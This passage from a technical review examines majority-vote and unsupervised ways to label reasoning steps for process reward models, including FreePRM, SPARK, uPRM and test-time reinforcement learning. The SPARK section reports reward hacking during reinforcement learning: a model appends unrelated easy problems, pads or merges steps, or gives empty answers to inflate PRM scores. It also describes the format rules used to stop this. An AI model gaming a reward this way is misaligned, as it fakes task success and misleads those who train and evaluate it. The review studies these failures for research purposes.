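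Without gold answers, the vote share is the natural substitute for the success rate. In the handshake example, the valid step then scores 0.1 / 0.48 ≈ 0.21 and the five-hands step scores the maximum of 1, so the order is still reversed. Selecting questions by vote share would also keep those where the model's samples agree most strongly on a wrong answer.

Other repairs have a similar limitation. Xie and colleagues use a second language model to judge whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step in question. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, this raised label accuracy from 61% to 71% for continuations written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on the corrected labels raised a PRM's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. The score reached 57.4 when the researchers also replaced labels that differed sharply from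 the PRM's own predictions and retrained it several times.

The judge could make the labels worse when the majority answer is wrong. A continuation that starts from the four-hands step and ends in 15 has probably abandoned that step along the way. If the judge discards it, the valid step loses its only success, so its hard label drops from 1 to 0. Replacing labels with the PRM's predictions is more promising, since a PRM trained mostly on correct majorities might override the bad labels. However, Xie and colleagues tried this only on labels from gold answers.

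*Athena* (2025), which trains PRMs for problems with images, instead compares labels from a weak and a strong model. It keeps only those on which both agree, because the two models tend to err in opposite directions. In a sample of only 50 questions, the kept labels were 94.1% accurate, compared with 78.2% and 83.4% for the two models separately. When the target is a majority answer, however, the models' agreement that a step leads to 15 is not evidence that 15 is correct.

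Sampling also adds error. From a prefix with a true success rate of 50%, the score from 16 continuations has a standard deviation of 0.125, so the same prefix can easily score about 0.4 in one sample and 0.6 in another. To account for this, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM to predict a probability distribution over the success rate, fitted to the number of successful continuations. On visual mathematics and reasoning problems, using both the predicted rate and its uncertainty to choose among 16 solutions improved accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard PRM, averaged over four benchmarks. This method addresses only sampling noise. If nine out of ten continuations end in 15, that is good evidence that the prefix leads to 15, but not that 15 is correct, so a model trained on vote scores could confidently give the prefix a high score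 even if 15 is wrong.

### Copying the verdict to every step

Writing continuations from every prefix takes a lot of compute. A method that needs much less copies the verdict on the final answer to all the steps, so every step gets a 1 if the answer is correct and a 0 if it's wrong. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a PRM this way in *FreePRM*. The labels are crude, since a solution with nine valid steps and an error at the end gets ten zeros.

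FreePRM softens the copied labels by giving each step three probabilities that add up to 1: right ($p^r$), wrong ($p^w$) and a buffer ($p^b$) for steps whose quality is unclear. If the copied label is 1, training pushes $p^r + p^b$ toward 1, and if it's 0, training pushes $p^w + p^b$ toward 1. The PRM can thus put an ambiguous step in the buffer instead of fitting a label that may be wrong.

The PRM could also satisfy every label by putting all steps in the buffer. To prevent this, training includes the buffer only at random, through a factor $\beta_t$ that equals 1 with probability $p^b_t$ and 0 otherwise. For a solution with $T$ steps and copied label $y$, the loss is

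$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\left[\,y\log(p^r_t+\beta_t p^b_t) + (1-y)\log(p^w_t+\beta_t p^b_t)\right].$$

Suppose a flawed step has the copied label 1 and the PRM gives it $p^r = 0.1$, $p^w = 0.3$ and $p^b = 0.6$. The loss is 0.36 when the buffer counts and 2.30 when it doesn't, or about 1.13 on average. This average is about half the loss without the buffer, so training pushes the PRM less strongly to call the step right. The weight $\alpha_t$ is 1 except at the last step, where the verdict is most informative. At that step, the method removes the buffer and raises the weight, and a weight of 3 gives the best results.

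FreePRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels and 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K's human labels. The copied labels don't seem to account for most of this score. With a fifth of the data, the method scored only 28.5 without either the random factor or the extra weight on the last step. Adding the random factor raised the score to 34.3, and adding the weight as well raised it to 49.1. These scores are somewhat unstable, since doubling the data lowered the score from 49.1 to 41.7, but the last-step weight had a larger effect than that.

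Sun and colleagues took their verdicts from gold answers, as did *TrajSelector* (2025), which uses the same three categories to choose among several solutions. Copying a verdict from the vote would have much the same effect as vote-based Monte Carlo labeling. The steps that follow any prefix of a solution are one continuation of that prefix, so the copied label is a Monte Carlo score with $K = 1$. Its average over many solutions that share a prefix converges to the same value as the score from many continuations. With 15 as the majority answer, the four-hands step would still average about 0.1 and the five-hands step about 0.9.

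The buffer helps most when similar steps get conflicting labels, as the opening steps of right and wrong solutions often do. It helps less when a false answer has a strong majority, because nearly every solution containing the popular mistake gets the same label and few conflicts arise. A false majority affects the last step even more, because the step that states the false answer gets a wrong label with three times the usual weight and no buffer.

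Some methods score steps without training on step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains an outcome reward model on verdicts about whole solutions. Its score for a solution $y$ is $c\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, where $\pi_\theta(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the trained model and a fixed reference model assign to the solution, and $c$ is a constant. The probability of a text is a product over its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), so the score is a sum with one term per token, and a step's score is the sum of its tokens' terms. Training on Math-Shepherd's step labels as well brought no further improvement. The method still needs correct verdicts, however. A false majority would train the model to give wrong solutions higher total scores, which requires raising the scores of some of their tokens.

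### Tests of vote-derived labels

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a PRM on Monte Carlo step labels computed from a majority answer and then checks those labels, or the PRM, against human judgments. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) covers several ways to avoid step annotations, including outcome verdicts, reference solutions and a model's evaluation of its own reasoning, but doesn't list this one. The case for vote-based step labels therefore rests on related experiments.

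The closest evidence is a small test in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced test-time reinforcement learning. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, using majority votes to judge answers, and compared three reinforcement learning algorithms, PRIME, GRPO and PPO. PRIME learns token-level log-ratio rewards from outcome verdicts while the model trains (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). GRPO and PPO used no step-level rewards in this test, and PRIME's accuracy curve stayed close to theirs. Process rewards learned from a vote therefore brought no obvious benefit or harm on a benchmark where the vote is right about two thirds of the time. The test did not measure whether the rewards identified wrong steps.

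A vote can also score prefixes while a model is answering, without training a PRM. *ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model propose several ways to continue a partial solution and samples $K$ completions of each. It then chooses among the proposals at random, with probabilities proportional to the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reward of a completion and $\lambda$ controls how strongly rewards affect the choice. In one version, a completion is rewarded for matching the consensus answer. If 15 is the consensus, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda = 0.5$, the method would choose the five-hands step about 72% of the time and the valid step 17%. This preference affects only the current question, whereas a PRM trained on vote scores would apply it to new ones.

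The most direct comparison between vote and gold labels is in an appendix to *Better, Faster*, a paper on self-training by Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026). They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 1,000 solutions per benchmark from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Each model then wrote ten solutions to every remaining training question, and they fine-tuned it on a selection of the solutions with correct answers. In the appendix, they replaced the gold answers with majority answers. The benchmarks were GSM8K and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

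| Answers used to select solutions | MedQA | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before self-training) | 49.9% | 75.0% | 62.45% |
| Majority answers | 55.2% | 82.0% | 68.59% |
| Gold answers | 56.1% | 82.2% | 69.16% |

Majority answers gave an average gain of 6.14 points, over 90% of the 6.71-point gain from gold answers. The gap was larger on MedQA, where the models were less accurate to begin with. A simpler method that trained on every solution with an accepted answer gained 3.85 points with majority answers and 4.70 with gold answers. The gaps may be small partly because the training data still included the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, whose answers had passed a check against the gold answers.

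The experiment tests labels on whole solutions, with no step labels and no PRM, but one part of the method examines the steps within a solution. When a solution's final answer differs from the accepted one, a program searches for an earlier step that states the accepted answer, for example with the words "answer is D". It cuts the solution there and has the model give its final answer immediately. In the paper's example, this corrects a solution that had reached the right option and then switched to another. If the majority answer is false, the same procedure would remove a successful correction. A solution that first states 15, then accounts for the partners and arrives at 12, would lose everything after 15.

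There is also reason to expect vote labels to do more harm in a PRM than in this kind of fine-tuning, because a PRM learns from low scores as well as high ones. In this comparison, Zhong and colleagues trained only on accepted solutions, so a correct solution that lost the vote was left out of the data. With the same false majority, a PRM would learn to score mistaken steps as good and valid steps as bad. The fine-tuning experiment includes only the first of these errors.

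## Measuring agreement on the steps themselves

The labels in the previous section depend on the answers reached by continuing from a step. One can also judge the step directly, by collecting several opinions on whether it is correct or by checking whether other solutions contain a similar step. A false majority answer then has less influence, because a valid step can get a good label even if few continuations reach the popular answer. But language models, like people, will agree on a wrong step as readily as on a wrong answer if they share a misconception.

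### Voting on verdicts

*SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trains a PRM on votes about whether each step is correct. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checked them. Each verification contains an explanation and a verdict for every step, then a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. The voting variants use 16 verifications of each solution. The verifier doesn't see a gold answer, and agreement among the eight solutions doesn't affect the votes.

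One way to turn the verifications into training data is outcome-level voting, which takes the majority of the 16 whole-solution verdicts and picks a random verification that agrees with it. But two verifications can reject a solution because of different steps, so the step labels still come from a single verification. Step-level voting takes the majority verdict on each step and picks a verification that matches it on every step. Such a verification may not exist. For example, if three verifications of a three-step solution each reject a different step, every step is accepted two to one, but no verification accepts all three steps.

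A cheaper variant has the verifier write one verification, criticize it for missed errors and false alarms, and merge the two into a revised version. A hybrid applies this critique to the winner of an outcome-level vote. For comparison, Rahman and colleagues also made reference-guided labels, for which the verifier does see the gold answer. They trained one PRM on the bare verdicts and another on the verdicts with their explanations. These are the ProcessBench scores:

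| Source of the training labels | PRM | PRM with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One verification, then critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Outcome-level vote | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Outcome-level vote, then critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step-level vote | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Reference-guided | 66.4 | 63.2 |

All these PRMs started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which scores 52.2 when prompted to criticize solutions without further training. Single verifications from the larger model add 11.7 points, and step-level voting adds another 3.6. The best PRM scores higher than GPT-4o (61.9) but lower than the filtered Monte Carlo PRM mentioned earlier (73.5).

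The step-level vote's lead of 1.1 points over reference-guided labels is weaker evidence that voting can replace gold answers. The lead is small enough to be due to chance, although the vote was ahead on all four parts of the benchmark. The vote also combines 16 judgments, while the reference-guided setup has no voting stage. A vote among verifiers that see the gold answer might well do better than either method.

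A disadvantage of voting on verdicts rather than answers is that a verdict has only two possible values, so all the wrong votes agree. Extra verifications therefore help only on steps that the verifier judges correctly more than half the time.

### Rewards from the trained PRM

Rahman and colleagues then used the PRMs to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B during reinforcement learning on 17,000 other problems. In the basic version, the reward is the PRM's final yes-or-no verdict, given after it judges the steps. Measured on one solution per problem, average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 47.4% with the PRM that writes explanations and to 43.9% with rewards from gold answers. The PRM without explanations reached 44.1%, despite its higher ProcessBench score. Averaged over 16 solutions per problem, accuracy was about 45.2% with explanations and 40.3% without, compared with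 41.4% for gold answers, so only the PRM with explanations has a clear advantage over gold answers.

A reward without gold answers can beat one with them, likely because the PRM passes on the judgment of a 32-billion-parameter verifier to a model with 7 billion parameters, while a gold answer shows only whether the result was right. The PRM can also reject a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rewarding a model for agreement among its own answers can beat training on gold answers. When the team used the majority answer among 16 solutions as the reward, accuracy at first kept pace with gold-answer training but collapsed after 150 steps, as the model learned to give identical wrong answers.

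The PRM avoids this collapse because its labels are fixed before reinforcement learning begins, so the model can't change the vote. The model can still find outputs that the PRM scores too highly, which researchers call reward hacking. In one run, it learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. After a failed attempt at a question about walking speeds, for example, it added an exercise in multiplying a matrix by a number. The PRM evaluated the added problem and gave full marks. Rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

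Rahman and colleagues stopped this with format rules. A solution gets no reward unless it has exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer.

Rewarding individual steps created other loopholes. One formula gave 60% of the reward for the final verdict and 40% for the fraction of steps judged correct. A failed solution with three correct steps out of four gets 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. If the model splits the correct work into nine steps, nine out of ten are correct and the reward rises to 0.36. In one case, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training as the model spelled out simple additions. Another formula divided each step's credit by the number of steps, which led the model to put its whole solution into a single step.

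The most accurate version, selective advantage, trains only on steps whose verdict matches the verdict on the whole solution. It reinforces steps judged correct in accepted solutions and discourages steps judged incorrect in rejected ones. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks was 44.0%, against 41.1% for the basic reward. But solutions grew longer and longer unless extra steps were penalized, because the PRM missed most errors in long solutions. All these experiments used mathematics, where test answers are easy to check, so it's unclear how well the safeguards would work in subjects without answer checkers, which motivated the method.

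### Agreement among similar steps in biology

Agreement can also help decide which labels to keep. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about whether switching off one gene changes the activity of another. They sampled 351,000 solutions from a small Qwen model. A larger model judged each step under three different prompts, and three smaller models supplied Monte Carlo labels. The majority label for each step became its training label. Both kinds of label still use gold answers, since the judge sees them and the Monte Carlo rollouts are scored on whether they reach them.

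The method then measures how reliable each majority label is. Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the individual labels, so it equals 1 if all six sources agree and 0.75 if they split evenly. Neighborhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps in the whole collection, which usually come from other solutions. It is high whenever the sources agree on each neighbor's label, even if they accept some neighbors and reject others.

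Similar wording is a poor guide here because two nearly identical sentences can concern unrelated genes. One version therefore considers only neighbors about biologically similar genes.

Chan and colleagues tested the PRMs by having them choose among eight solutions, on a type of cell absent from the training data. Training only on steps with high consensus of both kinds used about 62% of the labels and gave an F1 score near 64%, about the same as using all the labels. Adding steps on which the sources disagreed but whose neighbors had high consensus raised the score, although those steps were poor training data on their own. Steps with low consensus of both kinds sometimes helped too, perhaps because some were hard rather than wrong.

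These scores measure whether the chosen solution has the right final answer, so they are only indirect evidence about the step labels. But they suggest that discarding every disputed step would lose useful data, much of it about harder reasoning.

### Comparing steps across solutions

The methods so far collect opinions about a step. Sunil, Venmathimaran and Kavitha (2026), in *IREASONER*, instead compare the steps of different solutions. They train a model that reads images, using images without questions or answers. One copy of the model writes a question about an image, and another samples five solutions. The solutions with the majority answer form a group $\mathcal{G}$. The method turns the text of each step into a vector $e_{i,j}$ for step $j$ of solution $i$, averages the vectors at each position over the group to get $\mu_j$, and rewards solutions whose steps are close to the average:

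$$r_i^{\text{step}} = \left(\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{N}\right)^{\gamma}\sum_j w_j \cos(e_{i,j}, \mu_j).$$

The first factor reduces the reward when only a few of the $N$ solutions agree on the answer, and the weights $w_j$ give early steps more influence. Training combines this reward, whose share grows to at most 70%, with a reward for giving a popular answer, and neither uses a gold answer.

The step comparison contributed fairly little. Training improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score across eight benchmarks by about 1.5 points with both rewards, 1.2 with only the answer reward and 0.2 with only the step reward. Adding the step reward helped on six benchmarks and hurt on two, both of which have short answers that are easy to check.

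The vectors may be part of the problem. Each one averages the step's tokens and ignores their order, so "subtract 3 from 15" and "subtract 15 from 3" get nearly the same vector. Changing one number in a long step also moves its vector very little. The method can therefore reward similar wording even when the mathematics differs.

In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare meaning more directly. Their method, step-level self-consistency GRPO, uses the eight solutions that GRPO already samples for each question. For every step, the model being trained judges whether each of the other solutions supports it (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). The step's score is a weighted sum of these judgments, where solutions that earned a positive outcome reward get a weight of 0.8 and the rest get 0.2. The method therefore still needs an answer checker, or some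 other outcome reward, to set these weights.

Suppose three of the other seven solutions are correct and support a step, while four are wrong and contradict it. The score is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the step scores well even though most solutions contradict it. With equal weights it would get −1. The score depends heavily on the gold answer. If the four wrong solutions share a false majority answer and that answer replaces the gold one, the weights switch and the score falls to −2.6.

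The scores then shift the usual GRPO advantage slightly, by 5% for a step one standard deviation above the solution's average and by at most 20% for any step. Across three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven mathematics and factual benchmarks was 1.0 to 1.8 points above the next-best method and 1.7 to 3.5 points above ordinary GRPO. Training took over 40% longer, partly because of the extra comparisons.

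The model's judgments were also imperfect. Hu and colleagues compared them with GPT-4.1's labels, which they treated as the standard. Over 95% of the judgments of support matched, but only 71% to 76% of the judgments of contradiction did. A step can therefore lose credit because the model misread another solution, though the loss is limited because the adjustments are small.

In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for intermediate conclusions that correct solutions share. They collected solutions from five models, kept those with the gold answer, and required at least three such solutions per problem. GPT-5.2 then listed the recurring conclusions, mostly formulas and numerical results, and the team removed those that only restated the problem. The benchmark has 5,577 mathematics problems with an average of 6.8 conclusions each. A program standardizes the notation and scores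 a new solution by the fraction of the listed conclusions it contains.

This fraction can supplement the final-answer reward by giving a failed solution partial credit for useful progress, but it works badly alone. When Yan and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B-Base only for matching conclusions, its accuracy on the benchmark was 65.0%, compared with 84.1% when they rewarded only the final answer. Yet it reached a larger fraction of the conclusions, 79.8% against 77.4%. The model had learned to produce the expected intermediate results without reliably finishing the problem. Weighting the two rewards equally gave 84.9% accuracy, and putting 60% of the weight on the final answer gave 86.8%.

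### Support for a solution's own answer

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) introduces CoVo, which compares a solution's intermediate steps with its final answer. The model samples several solutions, and their final answers become the candidates. After each step of a solution, CoVo computes the probability the model assigns to each candidate. Consistency is the fraction of steps after which the solution's own answer is the most probable. Volatility measures how late in the solution another candidate was still the most probable.

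If a rival answer leads after each of the first two steps of a five-step solution, the solution's own answer leads at three of five points, so its consistency is 0.6. The rival last leads after step two, so the volatility is 0.4. If the rival instead leads after step four and at no other point, consistency rises to 0.8, but volatility also rises to 0.8 because the solution changed direction near the end. CoVo needs no gold answer. It rewards high consistency and low volatility, with a bonus for exploring different solutions.

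The idea is that sound reasoning should make its conclusion steadily more plausible, but a model can also give a wrong answer the highest probability throughout. In the handshake problem, a model that overlooks the partners from the start may rate 15 most probable after every step, giving perfect consistency and no volatility. Another solution might count all 15 pairs and then subtract the three couples to get 12. If the model rates 15 more probable until the subtraction, this correct solution looks volatile. The measure shows how early an answer became the most probable one, which is only indirect evidence that the answer is right.

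### Scoring error positions without a vote

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes uPRM, a method that uses neither a vote nor a gold answer. It works with the probabilities that a language model assigns to the marks "+" and "−" after each step. Suppose a solution has $T$ steps and its first error is at step $j$, with $j = T+1$ meaning that there is no error. The score of that position is

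$$S(j) = \mathbf{1}[j \le T]\,\log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+,$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of the two marks after step $t$, scaled to add up to 1. If the probabilities of a plus after three steps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, an error at step two has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. An error at step one has probability 0.10, one at step three 0.11, and no error 0.16. Step two is therefore the best candidate, with a score of log 0.63.

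Models often judge better when they see several cases together, so uPRM puts about 13 solutions into one long text and scores their error positions jointly:

$$S(j_1,\dots,j_N) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[j_n \le T_n]\log p_{n,j_n}^- + \sum_{t<j_n}\log p_{n,t}^+\Big).$$

The probabilities for solution $n$ now depend on the earlier solutions and their proposed error positions, which serve as examples. The solutions can belong to different problems, so the method doesn't compare their answers. A PRM built on the same language model proposes the positions, and reinforcement learning trains the PRM to find combinations of positions with a high joint score. After training, the PRM evaluates each solution separately.

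The joint score is also flawed, because it can be very high when all the solutions get the same label, regardless of where their errors are. The developers saw this with the labels "the first step is wrong" and "there is no error". Once the model has read a dozen solutions marked wrong at the first step, it gives the same label a high probability for the next one, which raises the score. To correct for this, the developers subtract a penalty when more than 75% of a batch, weighted by solution length, gets one of these two labels. With 13 solutions of equal length, the penalty begins at ten. It prevents the extreme cases but doesn't test whether a more varied set of labels is correct.

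On the four parts of ProcessBench, uPRM scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8, compared with 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6 for a judge that uses the same language model to score each solution separately. The largest gain was on flawed olympiad-level solutions, where uPRM located the first error in 34% and the judge in 19%. But this judge is a weak baseline, because it has to mark each step without first writing out any reasoning. uPRM averages about 48, below the 52.2 that Rahman and colleagues list for the same model prompted as a critic. *SPARK*'s best PRM also started from this model and scored 67.5, though it had a larger teacher.

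When used to select answers, uPRM beat majority voting by up to 6.9 points. The largest gain was with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 256 samples per question and a search procedure in which uPRM chose promising partial solutions. In that setup, a 14-billion-parameter PRM guided a 1-billion-parameter model. The advantage was smaller for larger models, for which voting was already strong. In a test with eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, uPRM reached 60.1% and supervised PRMs reached 60.0% to 60.8%. This test barely separates good PRMs from bad ones, since the Math-Shepherd PRM, which is much worse at locating errors, reached 60.4%.

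The reinforcement learning results are more encouraging. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 4 points more from uPRM rewards than from gold-answer rewards, averaged over three benchmarks. A PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions was easier to exploit. Qwen2.5-7B learned to give empty responses after about 30 training iterations with the human-label PRM. With uPRM, it learned to stop after one correct opening step, but this took about 100 iterations. A correct first step contains no error, so even a PRM that judges steps well needs some check that the solution is finished.

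### Common mistakes and rare valid steps

Methods that compare steps across solutions rely on common steps being more likely to be right than rare ones. This fails in the handshake example, where the mistaken five-hands step is more common than the valid four-hands step. Comparing only solutions with the majority answer makes the problem worse, because about 94% of the solutions ending in 15 contain the five-hands step. iReasoner would give the highest step rewards in such a group to the most typical version of the mistake. Sunil and colleagues, who warn of this risk, found that the majority answer was correct about 76% of the time early in training and 93% near the end, so the early groups would have included many shared mistakes. Their schedule reduces the harm by introducing the step reward gradually.

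Hu and colleagues provide some evidence about which mistakes agreement can correct. They had a larger model find the errors in 2,500 solutions by Qwen3-4B-Instruct and turn each false factual claim into a separate question, then put these questions to the small model. In most cases it answered correctly, so the original error was a slip in reasoning rather than a gap in knowledge. Such slips affected 22.8% of all solutions before training and 16.9% afterward, while errors from gaps in knowledge fell only from 3.8% to 3.2%. One would expect this if slips vary between samples while gaps in knowledge recur. It suggests that comparing steps is most useful when a model already has most of the relevant knowledge, and least useful on questions near the limits of that knowledge.

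Rare steps are a problem even when the majority is right. If most solutions to the handshake problem multiply 6 by 4 and halve the result, the solution that subtracts three couples from 15 pairs will look unusual, although every step is valid. A list of common conclusions might include the intermediate result 24, which this solution never needs.

*ConsensusBench* roughly shows how often this happens. DeepSeek-V4-pro, which had no part in building the benchmark, solved 95.0% of the problems but matched only 73.6% of the listed conclusions. The other three models tested solved 92% to 95% of the problems and matched 68% to 86% of the conclusions. Some conclusions were probably missing because the model took a different route, while others may have been present in a notation that the program failed to recognize. Either way, correct solutions often lack steps that other correct solutions share.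 For DeepSeek-V4-pro, the fraction matched separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of only 0.63, so a low score is weak evidence that a particular solution is wrong.

One reward that Yan and colleagues tested avoids penalizing unusual routes. It gives full marks to any solution with a correct final answer, regardless of the steps, and counts the shared conclusions only when the answer is wrong. But this protection depends on the gold answer. If a false majority answer replaced it, the solution that subtracts the couples would get only partial credit, and every solution ending in 15 would get full marks.

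## Test-time reinforcement learning on the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards whole solutions, so it needs no step labels. It is called "test-time" because the model trains on the same questions it is then tested on, without seeing their answers.

### The training loop

Zuo and colleagues process each question as follows:

1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
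3. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. A GRPO update uses 32 of the 64 solutions.
5. When the question comes up again, the changed model writes 64 new solutions and a new vote sets the label.

Suppose 20 of the 64 solutions share the majority answer, and 10 of those 20 are among the 32 that the update uses. Each of the 10 has an advantage of about 1.48, and each of the other 22 has about −0.67. The update therefore makes the majority answer more likely, and it is the same whether or not that answer is correct.

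Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each benchmark, making 10 passes through MATH-500, 30 through AMC and 80 through the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The method is sensitive to sampling temperature and batch size. When either was unsuitable, runs on AIME failed and the model's output stayed highly random throughout.

### Accuracy before and after training

The table shows the accuracy of a single solution before and after training, averaged over 16 samples per question.

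| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
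| Qwen3-8B (without its reasoning phase) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

These numbers come from the version of the paper whose abstract reports a 211% improvement on AIME, which is the rise from 12.9% to 40.2%. An appendix to that version gives 159% for the same model and benchmark, based on one greedy solution per problem (always choosing the most likely next token). On that measure, the model went from 5 correct problems to 13. The accuracies are more informative than the percentage improvements, which vary a lot with only 30 problems and a low starting point.

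The gains are large on the three mathematics benchmarks but small on GPQA, where one is negative. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started only four points above guessing on GPQA, so its votes contained little information about the right answer.

Some of the improvement is sharpening, meaning that training concentrates probability on answers the model already favored. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's greedy accuracy on AIME was 20.0% both before and after training, even though the accuracy of its random samples doubled.

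Gains shrink as problems get harder. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They conclude that the model knew too little about the harder problems to learn from its own votes.

Another likely reason is that the untrained model often failed to finish its solutions, so it could gain a lot on easy problems just by learning to stop and state its answer. On the easiest level, its solutions averaged 2,339 tokens before training, not far below the limit of 3,072, and 624 afterward. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, repeated TTRL with this model on 370 of the MATH-500 problems. A third of its solutions had no readable answer before training, compared with under 2% afterward.

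### Comparison with the starting vote and with gold answers

A model trained on its own majority answers can become more accurate than its original majority vote, even though the vote is the only source of labels. Zuo and colleagues found that after they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, a single solution was more accurate than a 64-sample vote of the original model on every benchmark they compared. This is possible because what the model learns from correctly labeled questions can change its majority answer on others, so the labels can improve during training.

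The evidence for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is mixed. After training, the model is more accurate than the 16-sample votes that Liao and colleagues report on MATH-500 (73.0% against 65.0%), about as accurate on AMC (48.9% against 49.4%) and less accurate on AIME (15.8% against 19.2%). Zuo and colleagues describe an AMC run that ended more than 20 points above the starting vote, which is hard to reconcile with their table, where the gain over a single solution is only 20.3 points.

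In *SeRL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a similar method in which the model also writes its own training questions. They argue that one round of training can at best make a single solution as accurate as the vote was before that round, so continued progress requires the vote to become more accurate. In their experiments, the accuracy of a 16-sample vote on MATH-500 did not keep rising over successive rounds.

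TTRL can also come close to the accuracy of training on the gold answers to the same questions. Zuo and colleagues found that the two methods had nearly the same accuracy curves for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. In Shen and colleagues' experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 69.6% with majority answers and to 70.9% with gold answers. The gap was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 40 AMC problems, where accuracy rose from 12.4% to 49.5% with majority answers and to 88.2% with gold answers. Training went through these problems about 30 times, so the model may have memorized some of the gold answers.

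### Lucky hits

On AIME, TTRL helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B even though only 37% of its labels were correct at the start of training. Reward accuracy, the fraction of solutions that get the same reward as they would with the gold answer, was 92%. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call lucky hits, in which a wrong answer differs from a wrong label and so correctly gets a reward of 0.

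Suppose a model answers the handshake question ten times. The gold answer is 12, but 15 wins the vote.

| Answer | Number of solutions | Reward from the vote | Reward from the gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6, 9, 18, 20 and 30 | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

The label is wrong, but five of the ten rewards are right. In general, if a false majority has vote share $v$ and a fraction $c$ of the solutions are correct, the reward accuracy for that question is

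$$1 - v - c.$$

This is close to 1 when the wrong answers are widely scattered and the correct answer is rare. On AIME, the 8% of rewards that were wrong all came from the 63% of questions with a false majority, so $v + c$ must have averaged about 0.13 on those questions. With only two possible answers, $v + c = 1$ and there are no lucky hits.

Reward accuracy can therefore be high because the model is bad at the task, as Zuo and colleagues also note. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 12.9% of the AIME problems before training, so a rule that gave every solution a 0 would have been right about 87% of the time, only about five points below the vote's 92%. The model would learn nothing from this rule, because every advantage would be zero.

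The share of positive rewards that go to correct solutions matters more, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of it. The most common answer made up 16.6% of the model's samples, so about that many got a reward of 1, while 12.9% of the samples were correct. If 8% of all rewards were wrong, about 6% of the samples were wrong but rewarded, and about 2% were correct but unrewarded. Roughly a third of the positive rewards then went to wrong answers. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower, because the figures may come from slightly different sampling settings.

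Lucky hits also become rarer as the samples agree more. During training on AIME, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%. Reward accuracy fell from 92% but stayed above 75%. If label accuracy is 50% and reward accuracy is 75%, half the solutions to mislabeled questions get the wrong reward.

### Positive rewards for wrong answers

On a question with a false majority, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. In the handshake example, each solution ending in 15 has an advantage of about 1.53, and every other solution has about −0.65. Training therefore discourages the two correct solutions as strongly as the five scattered errors.

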